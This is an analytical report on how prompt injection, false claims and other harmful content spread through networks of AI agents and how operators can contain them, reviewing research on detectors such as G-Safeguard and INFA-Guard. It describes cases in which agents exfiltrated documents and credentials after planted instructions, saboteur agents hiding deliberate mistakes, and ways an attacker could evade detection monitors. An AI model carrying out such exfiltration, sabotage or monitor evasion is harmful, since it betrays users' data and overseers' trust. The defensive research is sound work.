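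In the clearest case, an agent ran in a virtual machine that could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. A malicious file contained instructions to upload the user's documents to that service using the attacker's key. The filter let the documents out because the address was approved. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The repaired filter also checks whose key a request uses.

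An approved address is a bridge, and whoever controls the traffic can use everything the service behind it can do. Operators who count bridges should therefore also look at what can pass over each one, because a bridge that carries only a daily number and a bridge to a file store both appear as a single link on the diagram.

Isolation also kept customers' security software out of the virtual machine, so administrators could retrieve records afterwards but could not watch the agent live. A firebreak that hides an infected cluster from its operator may slow the cleanup that containment depends on.

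### Weaknesses that clusters share

All the calculations above assume that infections reach a cluster from another cluster. Clusters that run the same model can also fail at the same time for the same reason, without any message between them.

During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Given the same prompt, copies of the agent in 20 separate clusters would presumably have done so in about 19. The 25 attempts show how consistently copies of one model can respond to the same text, though they are weak evidence of how agents respond to messages from other agents, because this prompt came from the user,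 whom the agent is supposed to obey.

This consistency may not show in the average success rate. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark of hidden instructions succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Once a text has worked, an attacker can reuse it.

T is an average, so it can hide differences between texts, as the average for the hub filters did. If 15% of harmful texts cross every bridge in the 20-cluster example and the rest cross none, T is still 0.15. But for the texts that cross, eight bridges give a cluster-level number of 6.4, and keeping it below 1 would require limiting each cluster to one bridge. An operator can check for this by sending the same test text over many bridges, instead of a different text over each.

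*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, analyses a shared model as a risk that redundancy cannot reduce. If each of 20 clusters has a 5% chance per year of a serious failure, the expected number of failures per year is one, whether the causes are independent or shared. With independent causes, four or more clusters fail in the same year 1.6% of the time, whereas with a single shared cause, all 20 fail together in 5% of years.

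In the paper's model, dividing the fleet can limit contagion, but it does not reduce the loss from a shared flaw. Compromised agents can also persuade others over a second channel, and if persuasion is contagious enough on its own, dividing the technical network no longer limits the size of the outbreak. The parameters are illustrative, so the paper supports the reasoning but does not estimate the size of the shared risk.

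Running different models in different clusters helps with both problems. Suppose ten clusters run model X, ten run model Y, and every bridge joins an X cluster to a Y cluster. Y adopts a given text much less readily than X, so T is 0.02 into Y clusters and 0.15 into X clusters. With ten bridges per cluster, an infected X cluster infects 0.16 Y clusters, and an infected Y cluster infects 1.2 X clusters. Over two generations the infection shrinks to 19% of its size. If every cluster ran X, it would grow by 44%. An attacker who reaches every cluster directly could still infect all ten that run X. The benefit also shrinks if both models readily adopt the same texts, as two models with similar training may well do.

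Limits on what agents can do depend less on the choice of model. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can reliably defend against the prompt that worked 24 times in 25, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing request whatever the agent intends. But these limits can share a flaw. If all 20 clusters send their traffic through copies of a filter that checks only the address, the same trick for stealing documents works in every cluster.

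## Can links be cut in time once an infection is noticed?

A triggered firebreak leaves every link open until a monitor or a person notices an infection, and only then cuts some of them. Ordinary work keeps its connections, but an infected agent can pass on the content until the cut. If a fraction f of its onward transmission happens before then, the reproduction number falls from R0 to

R = f × R0

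and containment requires f to be below 1/R0. At R0 = 1.8, up to 56% of transmission may come before the cut. At R0 = 5, the limit is 20%.

In the earlier example with R0 = 1.8, an infected agent infected 0.6 others per hour for three hours, so the operator has to cut it off within an hour and 40 minutes to bring R below 1. If R0 were 5 over the same three hours, the limit would be 36 minutes. Both limits assume that the agent sends at a steady rate. An agent that posts to a busy channel as soon as it adopts the content may cause 60% of its infections within seconds, and at R0 = 1.8, cutting it off after that can't bring R below 1. The links themselves must be cut within the limit, so an early alert isn't enough. An early alert came before the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but did not prevent it.

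Epidemiologists derived the same condition for isolating people who fall ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) argue in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms can matter as much as R0. They estimated both for four diseases and used a model to predict which measures would work.

| Disease | R0 | Transmission before or without symptoms | Prediction |
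|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Under 11% | Isolating the sick is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Up to 20% | Isolation works if combined with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Both would have done little early on |

By these estimates, HIV has a lower R0 than smallpox, but it is harder to contain because people transmit it for years before they look ill. In a multi-agent system, the equivalent of a symptom is anything a monitor can recognize. If an unsafe plan passes through four agents before the fifth carries out a prohibited action, a monitor that checks only actions will detect the plan only after it has reached the fifth agent.

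An operator also has to measure f and R0 at the same time. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* shows that the share of transmission from people with few symptoms changes during an epidemic and rises when control of visible cases improves. Suppose each infected agent infects 0.54 others before an alarm and 1.26 after it, so f is 30%. Faster cleanup then reduces the second number to 0.36, which lowers the reproduction number from 1.8 to 0.9 and raises f to 60%. The old limit of 56% no longer applies because it was based on a reproduction number of 1.8. A cut at the alarm would still reduce the reproduction number to 0.54.

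### Infected agents that the monitor misses

Suppose the monitor catches only a share ε of infected agents, and the rest keep transmitting as before. Fraser and colleagues' formula for imperfect isolation then gives

R = R0 × (1 − ε + ε × f)

Setting R to 1 gives the smallest share that the monitor has to catch, (1 − 1/R0)/(1 − f).

| R0 | Instant cut | f = 10% | f = 30% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
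| 1.8 | 44% | 49% | 63% | 89% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 95% | Impossible |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | Impossible | Impossible |

At R0 = 5, even cutting links instantly fails if the monitor misses more than one infected agent in five. Limiting contacts or making agents more resistant in advance lowers R0, which gives the operator more time and makes a mediocre monitor good enough.

### Which links to cut

| Response | What it stops | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on work in progress |
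|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the flagged agent | Further transmission from that agent | One idle agent | Its task stops, and so does any task waiting for its output |
| Also isolate everyone it contacted | Transmission from agents it has already infected, even if the monitor missed them | The agent and all its recent contacts sit idle | Most of a small team may stop |
| Close all bridges of its cluster | Spread to other clusters, including from infected agents that nobody has flagged | A whole cluster loses contact with the others | Work inside the cluster continues, as does any infection there, while handoffs to other clusters wait |

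Even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose three of 1,000 agents are infected, and an hourly check catches 90% of infected agents but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The check produces about ten false alarms and three real ones. If each agent has ten recent contacts and these are isolated too, false alarms alone idle up to 110 agents. If the agents form 20 clusters of 50, closing bridges at every alarm cuts off about eight clusters. Waiting for two alarms in the same cluster reduces this to about two clusters, but the wait raises f.

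Having a person check each alarm before the cut also takes time. At ten minutes per alarm, one reviewer can handle six per hour and would fall behind in this example. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* describes the same problem in disease control, where testing uninfected people delays the discovery of infected ones, and the delay does more harm when more transmission happens before symptoms. If the work can tolerate short interruptions, an operator can avoid the queue by cutting links automatically and restoring them after review.

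Contact tracing gives the operator more time. Suppose infected agents transmit at a steady rate, each one triggers an alarm d hours after infection, and the operator then also isolates everyone it infected. An agent infected a hours into its source's infection can transmit for only d − a hours before the source's alarm stops it. Those infected early have longer to infect others, and over many generations the reproduction number settles at

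R = (2/π) × f × R0

or about 64% of its value with isolation alone. At R0 = 1.8 over three hours, the time limit rises from an hour and 40 minutes to just over two and a half hours. At R0 = 5 it rises from 36 minutes to 57. This requires tracing to be instant and complete. Fraser and colleagues also found that a calculation which treats isolation and tracing as independent can overstate the benefit of tracing substantially when isolation is imperfect, because nobody traces the contacts of a case that nobody found.

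Message logs allow more thorough contact tracing than public health officials can usually manage. The operator can follow every message from the flagged agent, every message from its recipients and so on, and isolate all these agents at once. With complete logs, this ends an outbreak from a single source whatever R0 is. But if each agent has written to four others and 30% of recipients adopt the content, three handoffs expose up to 84 agents, of which only about four are infected. The operator therefore needs a quick way to tell which exposed agents are infected.

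Closing bridges can work even when the operator reacts too slowly to isolate individual agents. In the earlier example, a cluster has eight bridges that each transmit once per 100 hours on average, so the operator has about 13 hours to close them after the bridge agents become infected. Closing a network link doesn't necessarily stop local work. When Wu and colleagues switched off the network of one isolated software environment, it could no longer read data from another environment but could still run commands.

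Whichever links the operator cuts, it still has to clear an agent's memory and files before reconnecting it.

### G-Safeguard

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, automate the first response for agents that discuss a problem in rounds. After each round, the system does the following:

1. It converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and attaches them to a graph of who wrote to whom.
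2. A graph neural network, a model that combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it reads, estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker.
3. The system removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags. They can still read messages in the next round, but nobody reads theirs.

The researchers trained the network on labelled conversations between agents running GPT-4o-mini. They tested it on chains, trees, stars and random graphs with five models from 2024. In the prompt attacks, some agents argued for wrong answers to quiz questions or disputed correct solutions to mathematics problems. In the tool attacks, an agent passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and in the memory attacks it argued from false information in its memory. The table gives the share of agents that answered wrongly or misbehaved in five of the 100 combinations.

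| Graph, model and attack | Round 0 | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, DeepSeek-V3, wrong quiz answers | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| Chain, GPT-4o-mini, wrong quiz answers | 29% | 46% | 28% |
| Random graph, Llama 3.1 70B, false memory | 11% | 45% | 17% |
| Star, GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 3% | 40% | 4% |
| Star, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attack | 7% | 17% | 25% |

In the first four rows, the defence kept the share close to its starting value. Part of that starting value probably reflects ordinary mistakes. The last row is one of several failures. Tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it on all four graphs. On Llama 3.1 70B, between 38% and 50% of agents already misbehaved in round 0 of the tool attacks, so cutting links later could prevent little of the misbehaviour.

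A network trained on teams of eight also worked in larger groups without retraining. After three rounds with 20 agents, 26% misbehaved without the defence and none did with it. The figures were 51% and 12% with 65 agents, and 23% and 2% with 80 agents, the largest group.

These successes came partly because the attackers argued openly from the start, so the detector could often recognize them before they had persuaded many others. In the 20-agent group, 7% of agents misbehaved after the first round without the defence and none with it. An attacker that behaved normally for two rounds and then wrote to everyone would give much less warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the system identifies an attacker.

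### INFA-Guard

Cutting off the original attackers may come too late if they have already converted other agents. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared protecting a group against the attackers alone with protecting it against both attackers and converted agents. When converted agents remained active, misbehaviour after three rounds was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks.

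Their system, INFA-Guard, also uses a graph neural network, but it uses changes in each agent's messages since the previous round to estimate the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that an attacker has converted it. It then checks the results against the graph, since a converted agent must have received the content from a neighbour. If a supposedly converted agent has no suspicious neighbour, is more than two links from any known attacker and shows little increase in suspicion, the system clears it. Otherwise, the system flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour as the suspected source.

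INFA-Guard keeps the links and changes what passes over them. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. For converted agents, GPT-4o rewrites the latest reply to remove harmful content. Replacement makes sense in a debate among interchangeable agents, but in a team of specialists it could remove a needed role, for example by replacing the only tester with a second programmer.

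Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on random graphs, using the same attack instructions that Wang and colleagues used. The table shows the share of agents that misbehaved or answered wrongly after three rounds.

| Model and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, wrong quiz answers | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 68% | 13% | 2% |
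| GPT-4o-mini, false memory | 38% | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B, wrong quiz answers | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, false memory | 44% | 13% | 9% |

On the quiz questions in the first row, the majority vote was right 42% of the time without a defence, 68% with G-Safeguard and 77% with INFA-Guard. Part of INFA-Guard's lead may come from its use of a stronger model rather than from containment. INFA-Guard prompts GPT-4o to give the correct answer when it rewrites a reply, so GPT-4o was answering some questions for the GPT-4o-mini agents.

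INFA-Guard's language-model calls added 7% to the text the models read and 9% to the text they wrote, while G-Safeguard makes no such calls. In larger groups, INFA-Guard reduced misbehaviour from 21% to 9% with 20 agents and from 17% to 9% with 50.

### Retests and gaps

INFA-Guard's lead mostly disappeared when another team tested both systems on chains, trees and stars. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the two within three percentage points of each other in most comparisons. In one set of mathematics problems, with the agents arranged in a tree, 27% of agents failed with INFA-Guard and 23% failed with no defence.

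Yan and colleagues' own system, PropGuard, did better in most of their tests, although new systems usually do well in the papers that introduce them. It is the closest of the three to contact tracing. A trained inspector starts from the most suspicious messages and follows the links between agents and rounds to reconstruct the path of the infection. The system then repairs the source, for example by cleaning a memory entry, and makes the affected agents redo their later steps in order. This preserves more of the work than cutting links does, but it cannot undo an email already sent or a payment already made.

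Other tests of G-Safeguard gave mixed results. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted it to a recommendation system with agents for users and products, where it reduced contamination among the user agents in every case. *SAIGuard* (2026) reports that with G-Safeguard in place, prompt injection still succeeded 9% of the time, tool attacks 18% and memory poisoning 40%, averaged over four kinds of graph. It classes G-Safeguard as reactive and proposes simulating the effects of messages in order to act before they spread. Checking messages before delivery could bring f close to zero for the infections it catches, but it would delay every message.

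Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how often their systems flag clean agents or how much they reduce performance when there is no attack. The omissions matter because a test in which every run contains attackers can hide the harm from false alarms. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests a related detector that always labels the three most suspicious agents as attackers, so it would mislabel three clean agents in a team without attackers.

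Both systems were tested only against attackers that followed fixed instructions and did not adapt to the defense. The largest groups had 80 agents for G-Safeguard and 50 for INFA-Guard, so the results are weak evidence about fleets of a thousand or more. An attacker that knew how the detector worked could word its messages like ordinary ones or hold back until it could reach many agents at once. It could also make innocent agents look suspicious so that the firebreak would halt their work.

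## What have experiments on teams of language models found?

Several research groups have given similar teams of agents different communication graphs and measured how much damage harmful or faulty messages did. Most of the teams had between three and six agents. The groups found that the damage depends on where those messages start, but their results conflict on whether a team with a central coordinator is safer than one without.

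### Wrong answers in five graphs

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranged six GPT-4o-mini agents in five graphs. One agent was told to argue for wrong answers with plausible reasons. Each agent first answered a question alone. Then, in each of ten rounds, it read its neighbours' answers and reasons and answered again. The table shows the other five agents' accuracy before any exchange and after the last round, averaged over three runs.

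| Graph | 153 true-or-false statements | 127 common-sense questions | 113 maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 87% → 84% |
| Ring | 94% → 78% | 64% → 61% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree | 94% → 75% | 63% → 57% | 88% → 83% |
| Star | 95% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 87% → 85% |
| Complete graph | 94% → 80% | 64% → 58% | 87% → 86% |

The star's accuracy on the true-or-false statements fell by 28 percentage points, or 29.7% of its starting accuracy. Other papers usually quote the 29.7% figure. Yu and colleagues conclude that teams with more links are more vulnerable, but their table only partly supports this. The complete graph has the most links, yet it lost less accuracy on the true-or-false statements than the ring, the tree and the star, and it did best of all on the maths problems.

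The attacker's position explains some of this. *NetSafe* reports scores for how short each graph's paths are and how central the attacker is. The star's scores match a graph in which the attacker is the hub and the five outer agents also form a ring. In the chain, the attacker sits at one end and only one agent reads its messages. The comparison therefore changes both the number of links and the number of agents that read the attacker's messages directly.

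The attacker has five readers in both the star and the complete graph. Each of those readers also reads four honest agents in the complete graph, but only two in the star. This may be why the complete graph held up better, although the experiment did not vary the number of honest sources separately.

The other agents also influenced the attacker. On the true-or-false statements, the attacker's own accuracy rose to around 50%, so the others partly persuaded it to abandon its instructions. An attacker that kept to its instructions might have done more damage.

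False facts spread much more easily than other harmful content. When the agents had to judge whether statements were stereotypes, their accuracy stayed above 99% in every graph. In another test, Yu and colleagues surrounded one normal agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo with five that produced harmful text. The normal agent's output scored 0.097 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other five averaged 0.92. Safety training teaches models to reject harmful text, but it can't teach them every fact.

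In the version of the paper published a year later, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that larger teams are more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is thin. In the star network, accuracy on the true-or-false statements was 66.8% with five normal agents, 74.9% with seven and 71.1% with nine.

### Private data and distance

In the experiment on leaks of private data described earlier, Liu and colleagues moved the attacker and the agent holding the data to different positions in each graph, which makes it possible to separate the effect of distance from the effect of the graph's shape. The next table covers teams of six agents running Llama 3.1 70B in a chain, a ring, a complete graph and two kinds of star.

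| Handoffs from the data to the attacker | Share of private items the attacker obtained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22–31% |
| 2 | 7–16% |
| 3 | 4–6% |
| 4 | 2–4% |
| 5 | 1% |

The shape of the graph made little difference to leakage between agents the same distance apart. Agents two handoffs apart leaked 15% of the items in the ring and 13% in a pure star, where outer agents are linked only through the hub. Adding links between outer agents raised leakage between linked pairs to 25%, because the data then needed only one handoff.

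Liu and colleagues' overall averages for each graph make the pure star look worse than it is against an attacker in a random position, because they count each type of placement once. A pure star has three types: the data at the hub, the attacker at the hub, or both on the outside. With six agents, the third type accounts for 20 of the 30 possible placements. The last column below gives averages weighted by how often each type would occur.

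| Graph | Reported average | Average over all placements |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25% | 25% |
| Star with linked outer agents | 24% | 22% |
| Pure star | 23% | 18% |
| Ring | 17% | 19% |
| Chain | 13% | 13% |

The pure star drops from well above the ring to about the ring's level. An attacker who can choose the hub would still obtain 26% of the items, so the random average is the wrong figure for an operator who expects a targeted attack.

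The choice of model mattered more than the graph. In the complete graph, switching from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o reduced leakage from 25% to 4%, while keeping Llama and switching to a chain reduced it to 13%. With GPT-4o-mini, the graphs no longer ranked in the same order, and the six-agent tree leaked the most, at 5%. These models date from 2024. Leakage mostly happened in the first two or three rounds and then levelled off, which leaves little time for a triggered firebreak to work.

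### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked how a false claim spread through agent teams built with six popular software frameworks. Two frameworks arranged the agents in a chain, two in a star and two in a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another. The experimenters planted the claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated the claim or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim in order to reject it.

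In five of the six frameworks, every agent became infected, and a reviewer on the team did not reliably prevent this. The claim advanced one agent at a time in the chains, spread to all the workers in the stars once the hub had adopted it, and reached nearly every agent in the meshes within three steps. Since agents normally trust their standing instructions, the test shows how far a falsehood spreads once one agent has accepted it, but little about how easily an agent accepts one in the first place.

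Xie and colleagues then fitted a version of the reinfection model from earlier in which time passes in rounds. If an agent reads m infected agents, each of which persuades it with probability β, its chance of adopting the claim in that round is

1 − (1 − β)^m

Infected agents recover with a fixed probability per round.

| Graph | Fitted β | Recovery per round | Share infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
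| Chain | 0.92 | 0.5% | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 2% | 82% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0% | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 2.5% | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the observed growth closely, which supports using epidemic equations to describe how a claim spreads inside a team. However, the fits do not test the threshold, because with a recovery rate of zero the equations predict growth in a star at any β above zero, and the other recovery rates are barely higher. Testing the threshold would require agents that recover often enough for some infections to die out.

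The fitted β is also far lower in the mesh than in the chain. The calculations in earlier sections kept the transmission probability per link fixed while changing the graph. If agents give each message less weight when they read more of them, the messages that remain after links are removed become more persuasive, and removing links helps less than those calculations suggest. The fits can't establish that agents do this, because the arrangements may differ in other ways that affect β.

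In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, infection depended heavily on where the claim entered. Planting it in the hub led to 100% infection in both. Most claims planted in a worker never got past the hub, and infection from a worker was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

Wording could overcome this resistance. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues injected false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether the claims reached the team's final product. A bare claim did so in at most 11.7% of LangGraph runs and 3.3% of CrewAI runs. A claim presented as company policy reached the final product in every LangGraph run and in 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs, depending on the task. Both frameworks connect their agents in the same shape, so topology does not explain the difference between them.

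Xie and colleagues filtered messages instead of removing links because they argued that rewiring a team disrupts its division of labour. Their filter splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks any that contradict them. In some settings, it can also check uncertain claims against outside evidence. The filter kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

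### An estimate of R0

Jamshidi (2026) tried to measure a reproduction number directly in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Two agents running each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions and exchanged answers for five rounds, while an attacker introduced false claims. These models are much newer than those in most of the other experiments.

| Graph | Estimated R0 | False claims as a share of all claims | Growth from first to last round |
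|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 9.1% | × 1.18 |
| Complete graph | 1.13 | 12.6% | × 1.37 |
| Graph with hubs | 1.21 | 13.9% | × 1.45 |

A defence that checked claims, reduced the weight of unreliable agents and isolated the worst ones lowered the three estimates to 0.61, 0.81 and 0.92.

The ordering fits the theory, but a reproduction number usually counts the infections that one agent causes before it recovers. Jamshidi instead adds up the modelled probabilities that each agent adopts its neighbours' claims in a round, and averages the totals over the agents. The ring had an R0 of 0.86, so false claims in it should have become rarer, yet they grew by 18%. Agents also make new mistakes of their own, which may account for some of the growth.

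The estimate also rises with the length of the experiment, from 0.78 after one round to 1.32 after ten. A reproduction number describes the start of an outbreak, so it should not depend on how long the experiment runs. The paper also gives the value without an attack as 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another, and lists a model as Qwen3.8-Max in the set-up but as Qwen2.5-7B elsewhere. These problems make the estimates unsuitable for deciding whether a real system is above or below the threshold.

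Each agent has 2.5 times as many links in the complete graph as in a two-way ring (five rather than two), but the estimate is only 31% higher. The average adoption probability per link therefore falls from 0.43 in the ring to 0.23 in the complete graph. The fitted β in *From Spark to Fire* also fell as the number of links rose. The grok-4.3 experiment described earlier could not have shown this effect because its design fixed the adoption rate.

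### Teams with a faulty member

Most operators mainly need to know whether the team still produces the right result. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems with two to five agents, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were coding, maths problems with hidden traps, translation and judging the quality of answers. In each run, the researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by altering its messages directly, usually putting errors in a fifth of the lines.

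| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Agents discuss the problem under a judge or critic | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages both ways | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one of the hierarchical systems, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. When a programmer in a linear system is faulty, the tester at the end of the line receives only that programmer's code and has to find the mistakes without another version to compare it with.

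The faulty agent never gave the final answer in any of the six systems. In the debate system it was always a debater, so the results don't show what a faulty judge would do. The comparison is also uneven because one linear and one flat system could only write code, and performance fell most in coding, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation.

Altering messages in the debate sometimes helped, raising performance on judging answers by up to 12.1% with GPT-3.5. The deliberate saboteurs did more harm with the stronger model, lowering performance by 18.2% with GPT-4o and 11.4% with GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues think this was because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make mistakes unobtrusively. Results from older models may therefore understate the harm a capable infected agent can do to its team, even if newer agents are also better at noticing errors.

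Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found nearly the opposite ranking. They disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, using three model configurations. There was no attacker, but messages arrived late, incomplete, damaged or not at all. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

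Almost all of this advantage came from one step, the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks the result or makes the decision. When that message was lost, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others, because the checking agent could get the evidence from another agent. When an earlier message was lost, the success rates of the three structures differed by less than one percentage point.

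Switching to a flat structure also fixed 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching the model fixed less than 5%. The graph mattered more than the model here because no model can use evidence that never reaches it. The model mattered more for private data, since it can refuse to repeat private details it receives.

Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice, and 76% of the failures they caused gave no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong. When a report is missing a qualification but otherwise looks normal, the recipient has no reason to question it, just as with a false claim.

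### Why stars and hierarchies give conflicting results

The studies use "star" and "hierarchy" for arrangements that differ in the ways that matter most.

| Experiment | What the centre does | Where the trouble starts | What the experimenters measured | Result for the star or hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty member | Compares answers or reviews work | Below the centre | Quality of the final answer | Smallest loss of three structures |
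| Lost or damaged messages | Depends on one route for its evidence | On the way to the checking agent | Completed tasks | Almost complete failure |
| Wrong answers | Argues for the wrong answer | At the centre | Accuracy of the other agents | Worst of five graphs on two tasks out of three |
| False notice | Supervises the workers | At the centre or in a worker | Agents that rely on the claim | 100% infected from the centre, 10–16% from a worker |
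| Private data | Passes messages between outer agents | At the centre or outside it | Private items the attacker obtained | 26–31% if the centre is involved, 13% otherwise |

An attacker at the centre reaches every other agent in one handoff, while an infected worker has to persuade the centre first. *NetSafe* tested an attacker at the centre, and Huang and colleagues tested infected workers, so a star can come last in the first study and a hierarchy first in the second without contradiction. *From Spark to Fire* shows both outcomes within the same framework.

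A clean central agent protects the team only if it can catch the problem. A judge with two independent answers can reject one of them. A supervisor that receives a single report can only accept or reject it, and one that simply forwards what it receives adds no protection. In the experiment with lost messages, flat teams did better because they offered a second source, as the debate did for its judge. In both studies, teams did well when the deciding agent had another source to turn to, whatever the structure was called.

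The accuracy of the agent that gives the final answer needs to be measured separately. A mistake by that agent, such as the judge in a debate, becomes the team's result, while a debater's mistake may persuade no one. Average accuracy across all agents hides this difference. If five of six agents are right but the sixth is wrong and writes the report, average accuracy is 83% but the accuracy of the team's final answer is 0%.

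The definition of infection can change the ranking as well. An honest coordinator might quote every incoming message in full and reject the false ones. *From Spark to Fire* would count it as clean because it does not rely on the false claims, while a simple search for the false text would count it as infected. If a message contains a customer's address, quoting it leaks the address whether or not the coordinator believes or uses it. Relaying everything verbatim is therefore much more dangerous for private data than for false claims. Malicious instructions fall in between, because the coordinator may ignore an order that the next reader obeys.

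Counting wrong answers has a different weakness, because the count includes some errors that would have occurred without an attacker. In *NetSafe*, the agents got 5% to 7% of the true-or-false statements wrong before they had read any messages.

### From six agents to a thousand

In both experiments that varied where harmful content started, it spread further from the centre of the network than from the edge. Leakage was higher when there were fewer handoffs. Chains of agents usually slowed spread, but in Huang and colleagues' tests they recovered worst from errors. Adding links tended to increase exposure, but damage did not rise in proportion. These findings come from experiments with different attacks and models, so they are more dependable than any single percentage.

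Experiments on teams of language models provide little evidence about thresholds in large populations. In a six-agent team, an infected agent can infect at most five others, and in a star or a complete graph every agent is within two handoffs of every other. An infection soon runs out of clean agents, even if it would have kept growing in a larger group. Small graphs also differ much less in their spectral radius than large ones do.

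| Graph | Spectral radius, 6 agents | Spectral radius, 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Pure star | 2.2 | 10 |
| Star with linked outer agents | 3.4 | 11 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 100 |

The theory predicts nearly the same threshold for a ring and a pure star with six agents, but not with 101. An experiment with six agents therefore cannot test one of the theory's main predictions, that a large hub lets a weak infection persist. Jamshidi calls a six-agent graph scale-free, but the term means little at that size because no agent can have more than five links.

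These experiments are limited by their length as well as by the number of agents. They ran for ten rounds or fewer, often with hardly any recovery, so their results don't show whether an infection persists or slowly fades. Jamshidi tested teams of up to 12 agents and found more false claims in larger ones, but did not follow any infection until it died out.

The larger populations described earlier do not fill the gap, because Gu and colleagues paired agents at random instead of connecting them in a fixed graph, and Passaro and colleagues' committed agents could not make other agents committed. A direct test would run several hundred agents on a ring, a star and a random graph with the same traffic per link, reset infected agents at a steady rate, and raise the adoption rate until infections stopped dying out.

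## When does cutting links make agents easier to subvert?

Links carry corrections as well as infections, so removing them can make an agent easier to subvert. An agent that reads five colleagues can notice when one disagrees with the rest, which it can't do if it reads only one. If an operator mostly cuts an agent's links to uninfected colleagues, each remaining colleague has more influence on it, and one of them may be infected.

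### One source or several

Whether cutting links makes agents easier to subvert depends on how many sources an agent needs before it adopts something. In simple contagion, a single exposure can be enough, as with measles. In complex contagion, an agent adopts only after several sources agree. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, credit the distinction to a 2007 article by Damon Centola and Michael Macy. Duncan Watts had already modelled cascades under a threshold rule in 2002, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) traces such rules to Mark Granovetter in 1978. The epidemic thresholds in earlier sections all assume simple contagion.

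Suppose an agent adopts a claim once at least half its neighbours assert it. If one of its five neighbours is infected and asserts a false claim, the agent keeps the right answer, because three would have to assert the claim before it adopted it. If the operator then cuts the agent's links to three of the clean neighbours, the infected one makes up half of the remaining two, and the agent adopts the false claim.

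Cutting links can start a spread through a whole group that the extra links had blocked. If every agent has five links, a single infected agent converts nobody. In a ring, where each agent has only two links, it converts both its neighbours, which convert theirs, until the claim has reached every agent. In a complete graph of 101 agents, up to 49 infected agents convert nobody, but a 50th causes all the others to convert at once.

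The next table shows the probability that an agent adopts a false claim under each kind of contagion, if each of its neighbours independently has a 10% chance of asserting that claim.

| Neighbours | One source is enough | At least half must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.2% |

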